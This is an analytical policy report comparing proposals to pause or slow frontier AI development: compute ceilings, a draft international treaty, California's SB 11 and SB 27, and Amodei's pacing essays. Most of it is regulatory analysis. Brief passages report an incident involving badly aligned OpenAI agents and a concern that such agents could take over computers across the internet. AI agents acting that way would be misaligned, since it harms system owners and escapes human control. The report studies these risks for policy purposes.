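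PauseAI does not specify whether its parameter limit counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. If it counts all of them, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would be over the limit, even if its training took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

PauseAI's condition about capabilities is much stricter than it looks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is only an estimate, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. PauseAI's effective ceiling for general models would then be about a sixtieth of the number in its proposal, and it would stop many new models that are no better than ones anyone can download.

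Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set a lower compute ceiling. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has several tiers:

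- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers can train what they like without permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run beforehand and show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

Runs in the monitored tier may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

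The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore enter the monitored tier without permission, but could not easily pass the ceiling.

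Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They chose a low ceiling because they don't know at what point models become dangerous and want a margin in case algorithms improve. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

The "Pause Button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite about the number. It mentions a total of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and a speed of 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed. A pause that limited only speed would therefore not cover a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, even though it could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in less than twelve days at full speed.

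Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered memory speed and how fast chips exchange data, both of which affect how well a cluster can train a model. They concluded that these measures are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger, though inspectors could use them in later checks.

Their paper differs from the others in proposing to build some of the controls into the chips, for example through caps on computation, licences, or a mechanism that shuts down a large cluster when it passes a threshold. The aim is to make a forbidden run technically impossible, or at least very difficult, as well as illegal. But counting operations on a chip does not show whether they are producing a chatbot or a weather model, so any exemption for narrow AI would need a separate authorisation.

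### Limits on a kind of system

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, begins with the systems he wants to prevent, which combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He proposes four measures:

- a standard way to count and report the compute used to train and run AI
- hard caps on both, enforced through law and through features built into chips
- strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, so that they must pay for harm even if they were not careless
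- regulation in tiers, with the most dangerous systems needing extensive guarantees of safety and control before development

Specialised systems would get lighter oversight, in proportion to their risk. Developers of more limited and controllable systems could also qualify for "safe harbours", which would protect them from strict liability. Aguirre wants companies to keep building what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it stays controllable and does not combine all three properties.

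Autonomy and intelligence are hard to judge before training, so the compute caps would have to prevent dangerous training runs. The three-part test is more useful for deciding who faces strict liability and how much oversight a finished system needs.

California's SB 11 focuses on how companies develop AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package of bills introduced on 7 December 2026 includes "a temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on two other bills from that day, identifies SB 11 as the one that would impose "an outright moratorium".

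The bills stem from a worry that AI could soon take over the work of improving AI. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors two of the companion bills, says in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. He stresses that this is uncertain.

The effect of a moratorium on self-improving AI would depend on how it defined "self-improving". If it covered only models that design their successors without human input, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each design. At the other extreme, a ban on using AI to help develop AI would affect nearly every AI developer, since programmers widely use coding models. A workable definition would have to fall between these and specify how much of the research people must do themselves.

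According to Newsweek, a companion bill, AB 1, would allow a more selective pause, in which California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend the training, use or release of a particular model. Another companion bill, SB 27, would slow frontier developers down. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, could override state laws on AI development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it in Congress when California's session opened.

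### Four systems compared

The proposals are easier to compare on particular systems. Suppose developers want to train four new models:

- the largest chat model yet, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which can work as an agent for days
- a distilled general model, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 100 billion parameters
- a protein model, with 10^24 FLOP
- a self-driving system, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a deliberately large figure that puts it above every numerical ceiling given here

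The table uses 10^25 FLOP as the Pause Button threshold. The results for Aguirre assume that his cap on training falls between the self-driving system and the largest chat model. The results for SB 11 assume that it covers AI systems that do most of the work of developing their successors.

| System | PauseAI | Draft agreement | Aguirre | Pause Button | SB 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest chat model | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped only if AI does most of the development |
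| Distilled general model | Stopped | Stopped | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Protein model | Allowed, perhaps with approval | Allowed with approval | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Self-driving system | Allowed, perhaps with approval | Stopped unless exempted | Allowed | Stopped | Probably allowed |

The proposals agree most about restricting the largest chat model. SB 11 is the exception because its moratorium covers self-improvement, so a company could still train a huge model with human researchers in charge. A company could also break that moratorium with a series of small models, which none of the compute ceilings would stop.

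The proposals differ more on the distilled model. It is below PauseAI's limits on parameters and compute, so only PauseAI's capability condition would stop it. That condition is easier to apply to distillation than to most training, because the developer already knows what the larger model can do. A new general model trained with this much compute would very probably beat GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-mini beat it on Epoch AI's index in 2024.

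Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That is five times what the draft agreement would permit for a model trained from scratch. If the developer started from an existing model, the limit would be 10^23 FLOP, and a run of the same size would be fifty times too large. A distilled model trained with just under the permitted compute could still gain much of its teacher's ability. Inspectors could prevent this by leaving distillation off the list of approved techniques.

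The Pause Button uses only a compute threshold, so it would allow the distilled model, at least until regulators lowered that threshold. Aguirre's approach would probably allow it too, but with more oversight if the developer made the model highly autonomous. SB 11 could stop it under a looser definition of self-improvement, which some people might apply to distillation because one model writes the training material for another.

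Training the protein model would take exactly 10^24 FLOP, and the draft agreement bans runs above that limit. The developer could therefore go ahead with the inspectors' approval, but a slightly larger run would be illegal without an exemption. Whether the run is legal could also depend on its numerical precision, because the draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation counted as two 16-bit ones, a protein model trained at 32-bit precision would be at twice the limit.

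The self-driving system shows how a rule about size differs from a rule about purpose. It acts on its own and could kill people, but does only one job. PauseAI would exempt it as narrow, and Aguirre would not count it among his most dangerous systems because it lacks generality. The Pause Button would stop it because of its size. The draft agreement would also stop it by default, but explicitly lets its technical body exempt self-driving vehicles. SB 11 would probably not cover it, unless "self-improving" included a fleet of cars that learns from its own journeys.

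### Who must prove that a model is narrow

PauseAI's text excludes narrow AI but does not specify who must prove whether a model is narrow. If a regulator had to prove that a planned model was general, it would need the model's data and design from the developer, who would have little reason to provide them if it wanted to train the model.

The draft agreement puts the burden on developers by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without explicit authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could settle before training whether a model would meet that definition, and the presumption avoids having to argue about it. A company that wants to train a driving model above the limits must therefore get authorisation first. The head of the technical body decides whether the activity is safe,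 and either the United States or China can veto an exemption.

Aguirre's safe harbours would probably work similarly, because a company that claims legal protection usually has to show that it qualifies. But a developer would have to prove its case to the treaty's technical body before training, whereas under Aguirre's proposal it might only have to do so in court, after its system had hurt somebody.

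A pause can reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer has the evidence and a mistaken exemption could be impossible to reverse. A developer can often show that a model is narrow from its training data, despite the usual objection that no amount of testing can rule out an ability the testers missed. A model that learns only from amino acid sequences and produces only amino acid sequences will not learn to write software. A university could show that its model is of this kind by providing a description of its data and a few lines of code.

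A developer would find it harder to show that a driving system is narrow if the system also learns from books and websites so that it can talk to passengers. The developer would have to explain why the system needs the text and test what else it can do. The burden would therefore be greater the more doubt there is about whether a model is narrow, which seems right. But the regulator would need a deadline for its answer, because a slow review could amount to a ban.

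### Scientific models under a low ceiling

The largest biology-specific models fit under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP but exceed one of 10^24. The largest version of ESM3 took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Evo 2 about 2 × 10^24, so the draft agreement would have banned both unless their developers had obtained exemptions.

The monitored tier would affect more scientists. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall well inside it. So would the dozen or more biological models trained with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI found in early 2024. Each developer would have to disclose all its training data and wait for inspectors from two governments. This would be a serious obstacle for a university, and disclosing medical data could raise privacy problems. To address these problems, the draft calls for supervised access, records of who looked at the data,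 and protection against copying.

Scher and colleagues' draft permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. This work is still subject to the ceiling on training compute, but the draft names medical technology as a possible exemption. Medical projects could be allowed to exceed the ceiling, or be presumed approved below it. There is a good case for exempting a protein model for designing medicines, and a weaker one for exempting a model for basic biology. A climate model would have to qualify as another "safe" activity.

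The list of approved techniques could also slow research in fields such as biology. A scientist with a better design for protein models would have to wait for the technical body to approve it before using it in a monitored run. Scher and colleagues have a good reason to check new methods even in narrow models, because a method developed for one field sometimes works in many others. The transformer, the design behind today's chat models, was originally built for machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for language models by a factor of about seven.

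Some of this apparent over-coverage could be useful. Biological design tools may be dangerous in their own right, and an exemption for all narrow AI would include them. The draft lets its technical body test monitored models, and Scher and colleagues expect the tests to cover dangerous abilities in specific fields. A protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore get a safety review, which PauseAI's exemption would probably not require. However, the draft's reviews would miss dangerous tools that need less than 10^22 FLOP to train, and reviewers would spend time on harmless weather models.

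The draft would be better if it made approval almost automatic for models trained only on non-sensitive scientific data and kept full reviews for models trained on data about dangerous pathogens. This change would spare most scientists a long wait without exempting the tools that matter most for biosecurity. It would not need a new legal category, because the draft already allows a presumption of approval.

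### Relabelling a general model

Developers have a reason to claim any exemption. During a pause, a company could describe its next general model as a medical assistant, a research tool for chemists or the software for a car. Such labels can be uncertain even when nobody is trying to evade a rule, as with OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind.

A developer with a large exemption could also hide a general model inside a specialised one. Suppose the developer of the self-driving system gets permission for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses a tenth of that on general text. The language training would then take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft agreement's ceiling, even though 90% of the run was still about driving. An exemption should therefore limit the compute used on general data as well as the total.

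To guard against this, the draft agreement would let inspectors see the code and data and examine the model during training. It also suggests placing auditors permanently in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research, including former AI companies. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help, because members of a team that claimed to work on cars but was secretly building a chatbot would know about the deception.

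PauseAI also proposes inspections of developers and data centres, oversight during training and rewards for whistleblowers. These measures could reveal relabelling, but inspectors would first need a definition of "narrow". PauseAI gives one example, diagnosing cancer from images, which is an easy case.

Aguirre's answer relies more on incentives. Strict liability would make it risky to pass off a general, autonomous system as a tool, because the developer would have to pay for any harm whatever it had called the product. That might deter mislabelling when the likely harm is moderate. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owned, and a developer that expects to profit from winning the race may accept the risk. The compute caps would still limit how large a relabelled model could grow.

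The Pause Button has the simplest protection against relabelling, because its trigger does not depend on how a model is labelled. But it also stops large models that really are narrow. If regulators authorised exceptions, they would face the same problems as under the other proposals.

None of these defences works well without a test of the finished model. A sensible condition would bar an exempt developer from releasing its model, or otherwise using it, until testers have checked its abilities outside the approved field. If the model turned out to be general, the developer would have to keep it in secure storage or delete it, so companies would have less to gain from labelling a general model as domain-specific.

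### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and dozens had also exceeded PauseAI's. An obvious objection to both ceilings is that they would take away tools people use every day. A hospital or software company that relies on a 2026 model would not accept GPT-4 or a weaker model as a replacement.

The objection is strongest against rules on using models, but these proposals mainly restrict training. Under the draft agreement, companies could keep running their existing models in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues give current versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use of AI chips. They also note that nobody could recall models that people have already downloaded. Inspectors could check that a data centre is running existing models instead of training new ones by restricting the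 connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running models does.

Existing models would gradually go out of date, but developers could still make modest changes. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 42 billion more tokens. That would probably cover recent news and corrections to bad behaviour, though any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. The limit would rule out a major upgrade, such as the reinforcement learning in the earlier worked example, which trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens of its own writing and used 480 times the limit. The draft sets the limit for each run, so inspectors would also have to refuse a series of smaller runs that added up to a large one.

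Scher and colleagues defend a ceiling below the current frontier by citing arms control treaties, which show that governments sometimes accept limits below what they already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major powers scrap dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But those governments owned the ships and warheads, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models, and millions of customers depend on them. The draft is also less demanding than the treaties were, since it would not require scrapping any models.

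PauseAI's proposal has no explicit rule for existing models. PauseAI describes it as a pause on training, which suggests that these models could stay in use, but the proposal would allow deployment only after checks had found no dangerous capabilities. If the agency applied that condition to models already on the market, it could force companies to withdraw some of the best ones. Models with serious hacking skills would be the most likely to fail the checks. A treaty based on this text would need to state whether companies must seek approval for models they have already released.

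Aguirre's caps on operation could affect existing models more directly. Suppose the cap were 10^20 FLOP per second, the figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite for clusters. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so the cap would allow it to generate 125 million tokens a second. If the cap applied to a single agent, it would barely constrain it. If it applied to a company's whole service, the company could serve only 2.5 million people at once at 50 tokens a second each. A cap meant to keep systems from running too fast should apply to each system separately, because a company-wide cap would mainly limit how many customers the company can serve.

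The Pause Button targets training, but its limit on clusters could also restrict ordinary use of existing models, since companies use large clusters both to train models and to serve customers. Regulators would need a way to authorise ordinary use. SB 11 might allow existing chatbots to keep running but stop their developers from using them to design new models, depending on how it defines self-improvement.

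Letting old models continue also favours the companies that have them. Under the draft agreement, an established company could keep selling a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a new competitor could not train one with more than 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth as much. The competitor could build products on downloadable models, which would reduce its disadvantage, but it still could not replace the best closed models.

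The exemption for existing models also depends on those models being safe enough to keep. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. They accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, as their results in cryptography show. A pause adopted now would need at least some limits on what companies do with their strongest existing models, especially in AI research.

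A long negotiation would make this problem worse. Companies that expected a ceiling would have a reason to train the largest models they could before it took effect, because those models would be exempt. Negotiators could remove much of that incentive by exempting only models trained before talks begin.

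## How slowdown proposals pick out developers

Under a pause on training, a regulator has to decide whether a particular run may go ahead. A slowdown limits how fast a company improves its models, which a regulator can't measure from any single run. A company that makes forty training runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no run crosses even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Companies also make much of their progress between large runs, when staff test ideas on small models, generate data and have existing models write code.

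The company may also keep its most advanced model in-house, where a rule triggered by release would never apply to it. A rule based on the size of a training run can miss a new model that builds on a covered one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine that a model above the compute threshold discovers a much better design, which its developer uses to train a new model below the threshold. To cover the new model, a legislator would have to trace its origins and decide how much of the discovery to credit to the first model, to other models and to people. A rule that applies to the company avoids this problem because the same company built both models.

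### The case for regulating companies

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, and rely less on rules about particular models or uses. They call this entity-based regulation. They do not argue for a slowdown. They mention duties ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, but endorse none in particular.

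They argue, in part, that training compute is getting harder to define. A law would have to specify, for example, how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. American states could answer such questions differently, so a company might have to treat the same model as frontier in one state and not in another. A trigger based on dangerous properties, however, would give companies a reason not to look for those properties.

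Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that no rule about individual models would address. A foreign government could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models could be dangerous only when used together, such as a highly capable agent and a weaker model trained on secret data about biological threats.

American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, while it regulates medicines product by product. The paper attributes the difference to how the risks arise. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, but a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it has left the factory. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, since they keep changing their models and run them for customers every day.

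The comparison suits a slowdown even better than it suits the safety rules Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. A regulator can track a company's research budget, chips and staff from month to month without deciding where one model ends and the next begins.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only work on advanced models that are trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" and meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. They deliberately exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. Their trigger still depends on generality, but a regulator would apply the test to a budget instead of a finished model. This is an advantage because budgets exist before models do. But a developer may use the same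 chips and engineers for both general and narrow models, so somebody would have to divide the costs between them.

One objection is that a company could split itself into several smaller ones, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. In banking law, for example, they look at who controls a group of companies. An attempt to split up a frontier firm would also be easy to notice, because there are only five to ten in America.

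They give more weight to the objection that an entity-based rule would miss dangerous models some way behind the frontier. If many small developers could build models that help people make biological weapons, a law covering only the largest companies would do little to prevent this. They suggest a separate set of rules for those developers if there are few enough of them, and admit they have no very good answer if there are many. This gap is serious for a law against misuse but matters less for a slowdown, which is meant to restrain the companies advancing the frontier.

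### Revenue, research spending and compute

Most laws and proposals combine a test of the company's size with a test of its models. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, these are developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the revenue test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

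In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold and an alternative to the revenue test. The proposal was for a federal safety law that would let the government block dangerous releases, not for a slowdown. SB 27 uses the same compute threshold but has no revenue test.

| Rule | Models | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large frontier developers | A foundation model above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
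| Anthropic's proposal | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| SB 27 | At least one model above 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months |
| Carnegie sample wording | No compute threshold | Over $1 billion on research into broad models, last year or planned for this year |

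Four invented companies show how much the choice matters. The results follow from the wording in the table above.

| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic | SB 27 | Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with nothing to sell, spending $2 billion a year on general models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software firm with $600 million in AI revenue, $300 million in research and a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No |
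| Start-up with $50 million in revenue, $200 million in research and a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with $100 million in revenue, spending $3 billion a year on general models that all stay below 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably show how fast the company's research is moving, because a laboratory with nothing to sell could be ahead of all the others. A slowdown policy should therefore select developers by research spending, as SB 27 does, or at least accept it as an alternative to revenue, as Anthropic does.

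The last company in the table shows that adding a compute threshold can exclude a developer that meets the spending requirement. It spends three times the required amount, but only the Carnegie wording covers it. Such a company is more plausible now that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has disclosed how little compute many of the 2026 Claude models took to train.

Spending tests also have weaknesses. A company that owns its chips may record a lower cost for the same research than one that rents them. And if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every two years or so, computing that costs $1.5 billion today could cost $750 million in about two years. A spending threshold will therefore still need some changes, though Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that it will need them less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

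### Will the rules reach start-ups?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objects that such rules will spread beyond a few giants. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on 30 November that large companies would gain an advantage because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The article puts the proposed threshold at about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

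Sacks is right about the compute threshold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million in computing at 2024 prices, which many start-ups will be able to afford. However, 10^27 is a poor guide to where the threshold should be, since McCandlish's disclosure suggests that even 10^26 is too high.

The reply to Sacks is that the June proposal, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would not cover a start-up because of its compute alone. The company would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. If the bill in Congress left out the revenue and spending test, Sacks's objection to it would be much stronger.

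Even with both tests, the "eventually" objection has some merit. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that doubled every year would pass $500 million in a little over three years. It would hardly be a start-up by then, but it might still be far from the frontier. The agency could raise the figure in its annual review, but it would not have to. SB 27 is less prone to this problem, because a company can earn $500 million from AI without spending close to $1 billion on frontier research.

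Sacks's concern about competition also applies differently to a slowdown than to reporting requirements. A large company can easily meet a reporting requirement, so it may welcome one that burdens its rivals, but a limit on research takes away what a leading company most wants. Mowshowitz makes this point about the California bills. He expects them to put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the bills' main restrictions apply only to frontier developers.

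### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slowdown, is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason is that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI has become better at helping to build the next generation of AI. His second is the Hugging Face incident, which involved badly aligned OpenAI agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet.

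Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learned little about these risks by studying them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research.

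Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still rejects a pause, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

These arguments are stronger against a long pause in democratic countries alone than against a short one that China also joined. The first two also apply to a slowdown, which would likewise delay benefits and give rivals time to catch up. To address this, Amodei would keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. That approach makes both a modest slowdown and a modest pause easier to defend. The choice between them depends largely on how much delay the American lead allows, and on whether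 researchers need to keep building stronger models to learn how to make them safe.

What Amodei would slow is therefore the growth of capabilities, above all through recursive self-improvement. His September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreements between competitors difficult.
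3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators are meant to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in both finished models and the training process. Their work would mostly measure how a company behaves. Limiting the rate of progress also requires a way to measure it. One candidate is the record of pre-training loss that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December.

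The November essay outlines legislation based on the plan. It calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. A passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that a federal law should generally set a minimum and let states go further.

### Objections to companies setting the pace

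In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to decide. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they hindered it.

Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earned as much as Anthropic's own engineers, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, while evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the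 likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

This objection is strong against a voluntary scheme, in which a company can ask its evaluators to leave, but weaker against a law that requires access. Amodei wanted governments to impose the first step on other companies from the start. Karpf's worry about pay would remain under such a law, but a legislature could address it by funding the evaluators through a levy on the companies or by employing them itself.

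Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, also doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic statement about slowing down was not "a genuine call". Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the essays, which is for Anthropic to stay ahead so that its safety practices influence other companies. He argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by racing for the lead.

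Sacks draws a different conclusion from the companies' interests. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that they are free to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should constrain them instead of government approvals. One company can slow down alone, but if the others don't, it loses its lead and the frontier advances almost as fast. Liability is also less useful for slowing research than for compensating victims, because a model used only inside a company has no customers to injure until something has gone badly wrong. Amodei wants both liability and regulation and thinks neither is enough alone.

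The motives of the people proposing a rule matter less once a legislature writes it. A slowdown that mainly protected the leading developers would probably restrict newcomers more than the leaders, which is a reason to look closely at the details of SB 27.

### What SB 27 would do

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill's sponsors are California Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. SB 27 would slow research but let it continue, unlike SB 11, the moratorium bill introduced the same day.

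The most detailed analysis comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it. Lifland and colleagues describe two main limits, both starting on 1 April 2027.

Under one proposal, a very large frontier developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. This includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents that do research.

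Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing for research, 30% for customers and 10% for safety, and research is capped at 40%. It would have to cut its research computing by a third. But the cap limits only research's share of computing, not the amount. If the company doubled its total computing over the next year, it could use a third more for research than it did before the cap. It could also raise its research limit by using more computing to serve customers.

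The cap would favor established companies with many customers, which is a weakness of share-based caps. A company that devotes 30% of a huge stock of chips to research would not have to change anything. A laboratory that has no customers and uses 90% of a much smaller stock for research would have to leave half of its chips idle, rent them out or use them to sell services, even if it were the less advanced of the two. Mowshowitz reports that the AI commentator known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about share-based caps.

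One proposal would delay a company's use of a new frontier model for research. For a set time after the model's parameters last changed, its developer could not use it to automate frontier research, or use its output to significantly improve the design or training of frontier models. The developer could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues note that Amodei has called such a delay a "waiting period".

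If the delay were three months and a company finished a model on 1 June, customers could use it that day, but the company's own researchers could not use it to develop the next model until 1 September. Any later change to the parameters would restart the delay, so the company would probably set aside a fixed copy for its researchers and keep updating the version it sells.

Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research right away. They think the delay would matter most once AI was doing most of the research, when each new model could otherwise start designing its successor immediately.

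A California bill would cap computing power for self-improving AI. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety. According to Mowshowitz, these powers could extend to absolute limits on capabilities. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter and that the bill is aimed at five laboratories.

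The covered companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers. The reports would describe what their frontier models can do and include employee surveys, partly about how much AI speeds up their work. These surveys could show whether the slowdown is working, since a company might comply with the cap and still progress faster because its AI tools improved.

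The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap, the length of the delay or the share of global revenue that would set the largest fines. A cap of 80% with a delay of two weeks might change almost nothing, while a cap of 10% with a delay of a year would be close to a pause. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, quite optimistically, gain a year or so. Until legislators fill in the numbers, that estimate is better read as what such a law could achieve than as a forecast for this bill.

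White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the session begins in earnest on 4 January, which leaves 87 days before the two limits are due to start. Lifland and colleagues consider this timetable very fast for a legislature but possibly too slow for the technology. Their median forecasts for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers range from May to late 2027.

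### Ways around the bill

Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the cap and the delay cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, which it could use as soon as they were ready. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model under 10^25 FLOP to beat the larger, older models that companies could use after a delay of several months. If so, the delay would hardly slow anyone down.

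Whether they are right depends on how large the older models are. Suppose the delay is six months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a new model just under the threshold could match a six-month-old model trained with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls tenfold a year, the new model could match one trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would require a hundredfold fall each year. The exemption would therefore undermine the delay much more for companies whose best models are only a little above the threshold than for those with far larger ones. McCandlish's disclosure makes the concern more serious.

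The cap has a similar gap if research on smaller models doesn't count as frontier research. The definition of a covered company also has one because, according to Lifland and colleagues, only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold. A company with a $3 billion research budget could spend $2.2 billion of it on smaller models and escape the cap, even if it also trained one large model.

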